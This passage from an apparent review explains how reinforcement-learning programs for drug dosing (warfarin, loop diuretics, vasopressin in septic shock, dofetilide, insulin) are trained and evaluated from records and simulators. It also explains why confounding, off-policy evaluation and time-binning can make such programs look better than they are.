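But the averages can still mislead, because agreement may be a result of good control as well as a cause of it. When the INR is in range, the rules are to leave the dose alone, and most doctors do. Suppose doctors at two clinics all agree with the policy 90% of the time when the INR is in range and 40% of the time when it isn't. One clinic has steady patients, who are in range 70% of the time, and the other has less steady ones, who are in range 50% of the time. Agreement is then 75% at the first clinic and 65% at the second. The first clinic has 10 points more agreement and 20 points more time in range, even though its doctors dose no differently. Adjusting for age and illness would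 help only to the extent that they explain which patients are steady.

Petch and colleagues did test another explanation, that clinics which dose warfarin well give better care overall. Some RE-LY patients at the same clinics received dabigatran, which doesn't need INR-guided dosing. If better overall care were responsible, dabigatran patients should also have done better at the clinics with high agreement. The team found no such association among 9,467 of these patients (hazard ratio 0.96, interval 0.90 to 1.02).

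This clever check isn't decisive, because the ratios of 0.89 and 0.96 both have wide margins of error. If the two estimates are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so general quality could still account for part of the effect. The check also concerns only strokes and bleeds, so it doesn't test whether steady patients produce the link with time in range.

The comparison therefore gives some reason to think clinics should act more consistently on out-of-range INRs, but little reason to prefer the program to the rules. It can't show that a clinic would gain 6.78 points by adopting the program. Petch and colleagues want a randomised trial before anyone uses the program routinely. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a 2026 review, says the clinical benefit of machine-learned warfarin dosing still needs prospective confirmation. In *Machine Learning for Warfarin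 Therapy*, Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025) found that only three of 14 recent studies reported any safety outcome, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

### Results for doses that nobody received

Zeng and colleagues (2022) reported a far larger advantage for reinforcement learning in Chinese patients who started warfarin after heart-valve surgery. Their program recommended each day's dose from 31 facts about the patient. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* (Dryden, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the study's design. Of the 10,408 patients, 8,216 were used for training, 932 for validation and 1,260 for the final test. An "excellent responder" was a patient whose INR never rose above 3.0 in hospital and was between 1.8 and 2.5 at discharge.

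| Outcome in the 1,260 test patients | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent responders | 41.6% | 80.8% |
| No INR above 3.0 | 83.1% | 99.5% |
| INR of 1.8 to 2.5 at discharge | 49.7% | 81.1% |

The doctors' figures are counts of what happened, but the program's figures have to be estimated because its doses were only recommendations. If a doctor gave 3 mg and the program would have given 4.5 mg, the record doesn't show what the INR would have been on 4.5 mg. The two obvious ways to estimate it both tend to make the program look better than it is.

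One way to judge a dosing policy from past records is to count only patients whose doctors gave roughly the doses it recommends, but these may be the patients who are easiest to treat.

The other is to predict the INR that the recommended dose would have produced. Predicted INRs vary less than real ones. Suppose that a model correctly predicts an average discharge INR of 2.2 on the program's doses, and that real INRs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. Every patient would be in the range of 1.8 to 2.5 if scored on the prediction, but about 39% of real INRs would fall outside it. A fair test would use the same model to predict INRs for the doctors' doses and compare the two sets of predictions.

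The gap between 41.6% and 80.8% can't be taken as a treatment effect until one of these comparisons accounts for the patients who were treated differently. Fülöp and colleagues nonetheless convert it into a "number needed to treat" of three, as if dosing three patients by the program would produce one more excellent result. The target range in this study was also lower than the usual Western one, as Dryden and colleagues point out, so the policy wouldn't transfer directly.

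Dryden and colleagues considered reinforcement learning for their hospital in Toronto but had only 1,031 courses of treatment, which they judged too few. Instead, they used simpler models that predict the dose a patient will need at discharge. Before they introduced the models on the ward, 305 of 641 heart-surgery patients (47.5%) went home with an INR in range, compared with 11 of 18 (61.1%) afterwards. Eighteen patients are too few to rule out chance, but the comparison uses measured INRs.

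Even the earliest research in this field compared patients by how closely their doctors happened to match a program. In 2016, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford published *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, which described what they believed was the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning for drug dosing in intensive care. They used Q-learning to train a network on up to 48 hours of records for each of 4,470 patients on heparin, and the network learned to choose among six dose ranges. The paper predates BCQ and CQL and describes no restriction on rarely used doses.

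They then grouped the recorded doses in the test data by their distance from the recommendation. Patients whose doses were closest had the highest rewards. In the one patient whose treatment they plot, though, the program's recommendations settle at the average dose for all patients. If that is typical, the result may mean only that patients who need an average dose are easier to treat. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept using this kind of test.

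### When to leave a diuretic to the doctor

Loop diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water, which helps clear fluid from the lungs. Doctors differ about when to start and stop them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight days of 36,570 stays at one Michigan hospital by patients who needed extra oxygen on their first day. Each day, the program chose whether to give a loop diuretic, but not the dose. The reward was +100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if the patient died.

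The team published its procedure as a pipeline for other researchers to reuse:

1. They divided the 29,765 stays from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. They condensed 243 features of each patient's day into a shorter description and clustered the days into states, trying between 20 and 160 states. They chose 60.
3. They worked out how often doctors gave a diuretic in each state.
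4. They trained policies with BCQ and with a "pessimistic" model, which steers the program away from actions whose results are uncertain. They chose the settings that held up best across the ten divisions and retrained on all the stays.
5. They tested the final policy on 6,805 stays from 2019.

Step 4 also included a rule for leaving decisions to doctors. In 36 of the 60 states, giving or withholding the drug makes little difference to the estimated chance of survival. The team called these states unimportant and had the policy copy what doctors do in them. The rule reduces needless alerts, which doctors soon learn to ignore.

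In 22 of the other 24 states, the policy recommended what most doctors already did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, while doctors gave one on 34% and 35% of days. Overall, the policy disagreed with doctors' decisions 21% of the time, compared with 23% for the estimated behaviour policy.

Lee and colleagues estimated that the policy would lower the death rate in the 2019 stays from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two disputed states, they estimated a fall from 3.8% to 2.2%, and the interval for that reduction (0.4 to 2.8 points) excludes zero.

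Those two results largely reflect the same estimated benefit. A fall of 1.58 percentage points in 2,152 stays is about 34 fewer deaths, and a fall of 0.52 points in all 6,805 stays is about 35, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from two states. The evaluation method gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have, which left the equivalent of about 550 stays in the disputed group. At a death rate of 2.2%, those stays would include only about 12 deaths.

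Doctors may be giving too few diuretics in these two states. Lee and colleagues note that the patients were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may have made doctors hesitate. They also cite high levels of BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as a sign of excess fluid that a diuretic could remove. BNP was high in one of the states, averaging 540 against 397 in all patients. In the other it averaged only 406, so the case for treating everyone there is weaker.

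The team also tested the pipeline with parts removed. Without the rule for unimportant states, they found no usable policy, because every candidate differed so much from the doctors' decisions that too few patients remained to evaluate it. With that rule but only one division of the data and one way of defining states, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%. The worst policy from the full pipeline had an estimated rate of 5.7%. A research team that divided the data and defined the states only once could therefore have published a harmful policy from the same records.

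Lee and colleagues say that a usable program would need actual doses and more flexible timing, followed by a prospective study. Barrett and colleagues (2023) applied Q-learning to rhythm strategy in 52,547 patients, also choosing between treatments rather than doses.

### Confounding in a low INR

BCQ, CQL and the diuretic pipeline all handle doses that are rare in the records, but they don't correct for confounding, which can make even a very common dose look better or worse than it is.

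Suppose 200 warfarin patients have an INR of 1.6. Half have missed some tablets, and the other half have taken them all. The doctors ask each patient about missed tablets, and they mostly keep the dose the same for those who missed some and raise it for the rest. Nobody records the patients' answers. The invented figures below show how many patients were in range at the next test.

| Patients | In range after keeping the dose | In range after raising it |
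|---|---|---|
| Missed tablets (100) | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Took every tablet (100) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| What the file shows (200) | 83 of 100 (83%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The program is given only the bottom row. It learns to keep the dose unchanged for everyone with an INR of 1.6 and predicts that 83% of them will be in range next time. The real figure would be 55%, the average of 90% and 20%. The doctors achieved 75.5%, and even raising everyone's dose would have given 60%. Both actions are equally common in the file, so BCQ would allow both, and CQL would not penalize either as rare.

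If the file recorded missed tablets, the problem would disappear. The program would have two states instead of one and would learn to keep the dose in one and raise it in the other, which would put 80% of patients in range. More generally, records can show what a different dose would have done if three assumptions hold:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients in the same recorded state, the doctor's choice doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. In symbols, P(outcome on dose a | S, doctor chose a) = P(outcome on dose a | S). This has to hold at every visit, not only the first.
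- **Overlap.** In every state the policy will meet, doctors sometimes gave the dose that the policy recommends.
- **Consistency.** The dose in the file is the dose the patient took, and it would have had the same effect if the program had recommended it.

Researchers can check overlap by counting, and BCQ enforces a version of it. They can partly check consistency, for instance by counting leftover tablets. They cannot rule out unmeasured confounding from the records alone, because the records lack the variables that would reveal it. Nemati and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the poor heparin doses in their data were deliberate, mistaken or the result of ignoring guidelines. Lee and colleagues chose their 243 features with a clinician's help to reduce confounding, but warn that some may remain. If doctors withheld diuretics from patients who looked too frail for them, those patients'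 deaths would make the drug look protective.

Petch and colleagues argue that warfarin is a favourable case because their data contained everything doctors routinely use to set the dose. That is truer of warfarin than of sepsis, but their list of features doesn't include missed tablets, diet or antibiotics, all of which can change an INR. Some of the recorded decisions also looked absurd, such as a large dose cut for a patient whose INR was already below 1.5. The team reviewed these cases and found that doctors had paused warfarin, for example because of emergency surgery, and then restarted it. The learned policy made some equally strange recommendations, which the team traced to the same kind of interruption.

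## Judging a policy from old records

Before a hospital lets a program choose doses, it needs to estimate how patients would fare. It can't read this directly from its records, because they contain results only for the doses that clinicians gave. Researchers therefore use *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. One approach gives extra weight to patients whose clinicians acted as the program would have. Another uses a model to predict the results of doses that patients didn't receive.

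### Importance sampling

The weighting method is *importance sampling*. For each patient, it multiplies together one ratio per decision:

w = [π(A₁ | S₁) ÷ b(A₁ | S₁)] × [π(A₂ | S₂) ÷ b(A₂ | S₂)] × …

Here b(A | S) is the probability that clinicians choose the recorded action in that state, and π(A | S) is the probability that the new policy would choose it. If G is a patient's total reward, the estimated value of the new policy over n patients is

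V(π) ≈ (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a policy always keeps the dose of dofetilide, and clinicians did so 93% of the time, as in Levy and colleagues' records. A patient whose doctors kept the dose at all six decisions has a weight of 1/0.93⁶, or about 1.5. A patient with even one reduction has a weight of 0, because the policy never reduces the dose. About 65% of patients would match the policy at all six decisions, and their extra weight makes up for the 35% with a weight of 0.

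The weights matter more when doctors treat different patients differently. Suppose that 1,000 patients each face a single decision:

| QTc | Patients | Doctors kept the dose | Of these, went home on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800 | 760 (95%) | 684 (90%) |
| Long | 200 | 50 (25%) | 20 (40%) |

Of the 810 patients who stayed on their dose, 704 (87%) went home on the drug. That figure overstates the success of the always-keep policy, because doctors had already lowered the dose for most of the patients with a long QTc. Importance sampling gives each remaining patient with a normal QTc a weight of 1/0.95 and each one with a long QTc a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. The estimate becomes (684 ÷ 0.95 + 20 ÷ 0.25) ÷ 1,000, or 80%, which is correct for this group. The correction works because the file includes the QTc. If doctors had lowered doses for an unrecorded reason, the weights would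 be wrong and confounding would remain.

The basic formula can also give impossible answers in small samples. If 70 of 100 patients happen to be treated exactly as the always-keep policy would treat them, and all 70 go home on the drug, the formula gives a success rate of 108%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 100% here. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate vary much less from sample to sample, so medical researchers often prefer it.

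### How quickly the records run out

A policy of always keeping the dose the same is easy to evaluate because doctors nearly always did that. The table shows what happens to a set of 354 patient records, the size of the dofetilide study, as a policy departs further from what doctors did.

| Chance that doctors make the policy's choice at each dose | Patients who agree at all six doses | Weight of each |
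|---|---|---|
| 93% | 229 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 93 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 64 |
| 30% | Probably none | 1,372 |

With six patients left, one more failure would change the estimated success rate by 17 percentage points. The longer the treatment, the fewer patients there are whose doctors agreed with the policy throughout. If doctors had a 99% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of 120 hourly decisions, they would agree on all 120 for only 30% of patients. If the chance were 95%, they would do so for 0.2%.

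Unequal weights also reduce the amount of usable data. Researchers measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A hundred patients with a weight of 1 and one patient with a weight of 100 give an effective sample size of about four, so the result depends largely on whether that one patient lived. A team that tests many candidate policies and keeps the one with the best estimate may have found the policy that gives the largest weights to a few patients who happened to survive.

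The doctors' probabilities of choosing each action are estimates from another model. If doctors choose an action 3% of the time but the model estimates 1%, every patient who received that action gets three times the correct weight. This error is most likely for rare actions, which already have the largest weights.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the shortage of matching patients by training a model to predict the policy's rewards. It goes through the records and moves each Q-value towards

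R + γ × Q(S′, π(S′))

where π(S′) is the action that the policy under test would choose next. SARSA uses the doctor's next action at this point, and Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest value. After training, the average Q-value at the patients' first decisions is the estimate of how well the policy would do.

Fitted Q-evaluation can use data from every patient. If a doctor followed the policy for the first three doses and departed from it at the fourth, importance sampling discards the whole record, while fitted Q-evaluation still uses each dose. But fitted Q-evaluation needs a Q-value for the policy's choice even in states where no doctor made that choice, and the network has to extrapolate those values from other data.

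Fitted Q-evaluation can also repeat the mistakes of the program it is testing, since researchers often train both on the same data. For example, Q-learning can overrate a very large increase in warfarin dose if the few patients who received one happened to do well. Fitted Q-evaluation on the same data will draw on the same patients and appear to confirm the high value. Training the evaluation model on different patients would probably remove this error, because chance would have affected them differently. Errors present in all the records, such as confounding or mistakes in preparing the data, would remain.

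### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues relied on this kind of evaluation to judge the AI Clinician, a sepsis program they published in 2018. They concluded from past records that its choices were better on average than those of human clinicians. In The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review of a later study, Hrishee Vaidya describes the program as the most famous use of reinforcement learning in intensive care.

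Later researchers have questioned the data and the evaluation behind such results. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that dividing patients' records into four-hour blocks could make a harmful policy look good. They list the AI Clinician among the sepsis studies that did this. Luo (2025), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined reinforcement learning for sepsis with several evaluation methods and standardised rewards. Luo recommends looking for the groups of patients most likely to benefit, and testing such programs against supervised learning and simple rules. Even if a program does better than the doctors' average, a method other than reinforcement learning might do as well.

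### When to add vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower decision, when to start a second drug for septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first treat the low pressure with the vasopressor norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if the pressure stays too low, but they don't specify when. The study, known as OVISS and published in *JAMA*, used the records of 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals. The team developed the program on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on another 628 there and 10,217 elsewhere.

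They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's treatment into one-hour blocks. In each block, the program chose whether to start vasopressin, using 14 measurements that included blood pressure, lactate and the norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line review lists the rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure back to 65 mmHg or more within four hours | +1 |
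| Lower organ-failure score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Less norepinephrine over the next four hours | +1 |
| Death | −20 |

Vaidya points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same survival score as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also warn that the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so the program can earn points from the drug's direct effects whether or not the patient lives longer. That may be one reason it recommended the drug so often.

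In the 10,217 patients outside the California group, the program would have started vasopressin in far more patients than the doctors did, and usually at an earlier stage of illness:

| | Clinicians | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
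| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated the program's advantage at 31 reward points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients alone, the interval was −48 to 129.

To look at deaths directly, the team also checked whether the doctor's action matched the program's in each hour, and weighted the data to adjust for recorded differences between patients. When care matched, the odds of death in hospital were lower, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that ratio would mean a risk of about 35%. The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were also much lower when care matched (0.47), but the odds of being on a ventilator were about the same (1.00).

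The study had little direct evidence about starting vasopressin exactly when the program advised. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 of the patients for whom the program recommended it, but only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. Vaidya adds that the algorithm, unlike batch-constrained methods, did not penalise actions that doctors never took in a given state, and that the study gives no figures for the accuracy of its model of the doctors' behaviour.

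The result also depended on the team's choices, which weakens the evidence that the policy saves lives. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included no effect. The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.

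### The confounding objection and the reply

Doctors who start vasopressin late often do so because norepinephrine is failing, and those patients are more likely to die whatever treatment follows. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports higher mortality among patients who started the drug at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and attributes survival mainly to the severity of sepsis at that point rather than the exact timing. OVISS adjusted for norepinephrine, lactate and organ failure, but Murray and colleagues note that it lacked information on antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A ward that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and the antibiotics could account for the better survival.

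Kalimouttou and colleagues had anticipated this objection and calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away the whole association. The usual formula is r + √(r × (r − 1)), where r is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here the odds ratio was 0.81, so the risk ratio is about 0.90. Inverting it gives an r of 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, as the team reported. To explain away the association, an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both matching care and death by risk ratios of at least 1.46 each.

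That threshold is fairly low. The same formula applied to the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly be a factor that strong.

As another check, the team added details of the hospital and intensive-care unit to the analysis of the Pennsylvania data. The odds ratio was similar (0.87), although its interval just included 1. They also tested two associations that should not exist if the analysis was sound. The first was between matching care and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and they found no significant link. This is weak evidence against confounding, because severe illness makes death more likely but does not affect whether it happens in an odd-numbered hour. The second test was more useful. It found no benefit from starting vasopressin two hours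 after shock began, whatever the patient's condition (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). If prompt vasopressin were linked to survival only because better wards give it, this rule should have looked beneficial too.

Kalimouttou and colleagues still accepted that confounding might have obscured the true effect, and they called for randomised trials before anyone uses the program at the bedside. Murray and colleagues also thought the apparent benefit was larger than expected, because the risk ratio for death in trials of vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). But those trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs rather than when, and better timing might help more than the average result suggests.

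Even if earlier vasopressin saves lives, doctors may not need a program to tell them when to start it. OVISS compared its program with three simple rules, such as starting when norepinephrine passes 0.7 micrograms/kg/min, and the rules did worse. Murray and colleagues object that all three start vasopressin too late, and suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah takes OVISS as support for starting early, but not as evidence that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

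Starting vasopressin early may also cause harm that the reward leaves out. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, reviewed 155 patients at one hospital whose protocol set the threshold at 0.25, a little above the program's median of 0.20. Among the 57 patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, new atrial fibrillation occurred in 9 of the 19 who started vasopressin too early (47.4%) and 5 of the 38 whose doctors withheld it past the threshold (13.2%). De Nadal cautions that this difference comes from a small exploratory subgroup.

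A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should give firmer evidence on timing. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how each hospital alternates monthly between starting vasopressin at a threshold of 0.1 and at one of 0.4 micrograms/kg/min. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, it can test whether starting early helps, but it can't test the program itself.

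### When time blocks reverse cause and effect

Frost and colleagues examined a fault in how researchers prepare records. Nurses and doctors take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most reinforcement-learning programs are designed for decisions made at regular intervals. Researchers therefore group the records into equal blocks of time, called *bins*, and average the values in each. Of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data reshaped to regular intervals.

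They first looked at 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median gap of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median gap of 8 minutes.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 14 mmol/L at 10:40 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:54. With four-hour bins, both events fall between 8:00 and 12:00. To avoid showing the program the results of an action before it acts, researchers pair the action in each bin with the average measurements from the previous bin, in this case 4:00 to 8:00. If that average was a normal 7, the data will appear to show that the nurse raised the insulin when the patient's glucose was normal, and that the glucose then doubled.

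More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single bin and so had cause and effect reversed in this way. The proportion was high even with one-hour bins, as expected with such short gaps. If a 14-minute gap falls at random, the chance that both events land in the same one-hour bin is 1 − 14/60, or 77%. With four-hour bins, it rises to 94%. Averaging also merged separate dose changes into one and hid dangerous readings, since a low of 3 and a high of 9 average to a normal 6.

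To find out whether this matters for treatment, Frost and colleagues ran an experiment on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using the UVA/Padova simulator:

1. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours.
2. They trained a program online in the simulator and stopped at a version that reached about 70 to 80% of its best performance. This version played the part of a competent but imperfect doctor and produced 10 million steps of treatment records.
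3. They made several copies of the records. One kept the original decision times, one treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, and the others used two-hour and four-hour bins.
4. On each copy, they trained three offline algorithms: conservative Q-learning, a related method called implicit Q-learning, and *behavioural cloning*, which simply imitates the recorded doses. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination.
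5. They let the trained programs treat simulated patients who had not been part of the training, and compared the results with the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation.

Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when they learned from the original decision times. Programs trained on four-hour bins all did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the unaltered records. Two-hour bins did less damage, but no program trained on them outperformed the doctor. Treating every 10 minutes as a new decision led to a modest improvement with implicit Q-learning only.

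Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the unaltered records, but on the binned records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. The evaluation model was trained on the same binned data as the programs, so it overrated the same actions, which looked good only because of the reversed order. The estimates were far too high even though Frost and colleagues made the final predictions from the starting states of patients kept out of training. A research team with only hospital records would have seen the favourable prediction and had no simulator to check it against.

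Frost and colleagues recommend recording decisions at the times when they were actually made and using a semi-Markov process, which allows for gaps of different lengths between decisions, as Petch and colleagues did for warfarin. They think this may be necessary before such programs can safely treat patients. They are particularly concerned that a misleading evaluation could be used to justify a clinical trial.

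The size of the effect may be different in real hospitals. The simulated patients had only a few measurements, so binning may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would from a full medical record. The gaps between decisions were also random, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues tested no algorithms that build an explicit model of the patient, and the treatment experiment involved only insulin. They found very similar results in a simple navigation game, which suggests the problem isn't limited to diabetes. The experiment gives a reason for doubt about OVISS, which used one-hour blocks, but no estimate of the error, because it did not test one-hour bins.

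## Training and testing on simulated patients

Because Frost and colleagues used simulated patients, they could show how much binned records had misled their programs. A simulated patient is a mathematical model that returns a response to each dose. A program can give it thousands of bad doses without hurting anyone, which removes the main objection to learning by trial and error. But the program learns only how to treat the model, and real patients may respond differently.

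### The parts of a simulated patient

In *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, Augustin and colleagues (2023) built simulated warfarin patients from five parts, which would also suit most other drugs.

1. **The body.** Equations turn doses into a drug level over time, and the level into an effect. The warfarin version tracks 53 quantities, including vitamin K and the clotting factors. It even simulates the INR test, by adding the laboratory's reagent to virtual blood and timing the clot.
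2. **Differences between patients.** Each patient gets different values in the equations. For warfarin these depend partly on age and two genes. One of the genes, VKORC1, explains 27% of the variation in response, and patients of the same age with the same genes still differ a good deal.
3. **Differences between days.** Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so the simulator varies each patient's intake by about 10% from day to day.
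4. **Deviations from the plan.** Patients take their tablets and tests late, by half an hour on average.
5. **Measurement error.** Each INR reading is off by about 10%.

The dosing program receives only the measured INR, as a doctor would. A designer can add missed doses to the fourth part by drawing a random number for each tablet, but Augustin and colleagues left them out. That omission could matter because a program trained only on patients who take every tablet may raise the dose whenever the INR is low.

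### A dofetilide example

The sketch below applies these ideas to dofetilide. It is an illustration with invented patients and is not for clinical use.

The FDA text gives dofetilide a half-life of about 10 hours, the time in which the blood level halves. Twelve hours after a dose, a fraction *f* = 0.5^(12/10), or 44%, of it remains. The next dose adds to this remainder, so the level climbs towards a steady state, where each dose only replaces what the body has removed since the last one. After *n* doses, the peak level has reached 1 − *f*ⁿ of its steady-state value. The steady-state peak is 1/(1 − *f*), or 1.8, times the first peak, which is within the FDA text's range of 1.5 to 2.0.

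In a second patient, the drug's half-life is 20 hours, so *f* is 66%. An unrecorded course of trimethoprim could cause this by halving the rate at which the body clears the drug.

Both patients weigh 70 kg, have a baseline QTc of 420 ms and take 500 micrograms every 12 hours. The drug's volume of distribution is 3 litres per kilogram, or 210 litres, so the first dose would peak at 2.4 nanograms per millilitre. The sketch uses a peak of 2.0 because some of the drug is lost before then. It adds 20 ms to the QTc for each nanogram per millilitre, which is the middle of the label's range after a first dose.

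| After dose | Level, 10-hour half-life (% of steady state) | QTc (ms) | Level, 20-hour half-life (% of steady state) | QTc (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 460 | 34 | 460 |
| 2 | 81 | 477 | 56 | 486 |
| 3 | 92 | 485 | 71 | 504 |
| 4 | 96 | 488 | 81 | 515 |
| 5 | 98 | 490 | 87 | 523 |

The two patients look identical after the first dose, when the label's procedure determines whether to reduce it. After the second, their QTc differs by 9 ms. If a single ECG reading is typically off by 10 ms, neither a doctor nor a program could reliably tell them apart. After the third dose, the slower patient's QTc passes 500 ms and the procedure requires stopping the drug. At home, a missed capsule could hide the danger for longer. If the slower patient skipped the second dose, the QTc after the third would be 477 ms instead of 504 ms.

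The QTc response is less certain than the drug level. The label's slope is lower after three weeks than after the first dose, and loading falls between those times. If the slope were 12.5 ms throughout, the middle of the three-week range, the slower patient's QTc would reach only 484 ms after the fifth dose and would never pass 500 ms.

People also differ widely in how their QTc responds to dofetilide. *Noninvasive assessment of dofetilide plasma concentration using a deep learning (neural network)* reports the QTc of 42 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 27, before dofetilide and at their peak blood level. The average rise was 55 ms, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 5 ms to a rise of about 137 ms. Five volunteers exceeded 500 ms. The volunteer with the largest rise had started at 374 ms, an ordinary value.

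The risk of torsades at a given QTc is the least well-known part of the model. Suppose it is 0.02% per dose at 460 ms and doubles with every further 20 ms. If nobody stopped the drug, the slower patient would have a risk of about 0.5% over five doses, and the other patient 0.2%. If the risk doubled every 10 ms instead, the figures would be 3% and 0.5%. The 11 cases in the label's trials can't show which curve is closer to the truth. With a penalty of 20 for torsades and a reward of 1 for success, the slower patient's expected penalty would be about 0.1 under the first curve and 0.6 under the second, so a program could learn quite different doses depending on the curve. The QTc also leaves out other causes of torsades, such as low potassium and the long pause when fibrillation stops.

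### Warfarin in 1,000 simulated patients

Augustin and colleagues used their simulator to compare three ways of choosing warfarin doses. They first simulated the trials that normally precede a drug's approval, with 60, 100 and 1,000 patients, and developed all three methods from those data:

- A regression model predicted one fixed daily dose from the patient's age and genes.
- A pharmacological model, simpler than the simulator itself, began with the patient's age and genes. It then adjusted its equations to fit each new INR and calculated the doses that should bring the patient to 2.5.
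- A deep reinforcement-learning program chose among 58 doses according to the patient's age, genes and latest INR. It learned by Q-learning, through trial and error on patients simulated with the pharmacological model.

Each method then treated the same 1,000 new simulated patients for 19 days, with an INR test before every daily dose. The team switched off the usual safety limits to expose any weaknesses.

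| | Pharmacological model | Reinforcement learning | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range on the last day | 75.1% | 65.8% | 47.0% |
| Median time in range | 74% | 68% | 45% |
| Went above the range at some point | 95.9% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Highest INR in any patient | 4.91 | 29.03 | 7.99 |

Reinforcement learning comes a respectable second on the first two rows. But an INR of 29, which would put a real patient in grave danger of bleeding, would not show up in an average.

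The learned policy overshot because it used one dosing rule for all patients of the same age and genotype, adjusting the dose after each INR without estimating the individual patient's sensitivity. The first dose had to be large enough to bring the least sensitive patients into range, so the policy started each of the three patients whose treatment the team plotted on more than 20 mg. The INRs of more sensitive patients rose too high, and the policy then cut their doses sharply.

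The pharmacological model did learn this. It too began with large doses, 30 mg in the plotted patients, because it underestimated their early response. Nearly all its patients' INRs rose above the range, though none rose far above it, and by the last day none exceeded 3.9.

The learned policy failed at high INRs. It recommended raising the dose to 5 mg once the INR reached 4.3 for one group of patients and 5.05 for another. Training had produced few such readings because warfarin can take up to 10 days to have its full effect. A single large random dose hardly moved the next day's INR, and random exploration seldom produced several large doses in a row. The program's estimates for high INRs were therefore little better than guesses. Most patients never reached those levels, but those who did could receive more warfarin, which pushed their INR higher still.

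The delay also breaks the Markov assumption. A patient whose INR is 2.5 after two weeks on the same dose differs from one whose INR is 2.5 the day after a very large dose, but the program represented both patients with the same state. Augustin and colleagues note that an earlier warfarin program improved when its state included more than one recent INR.

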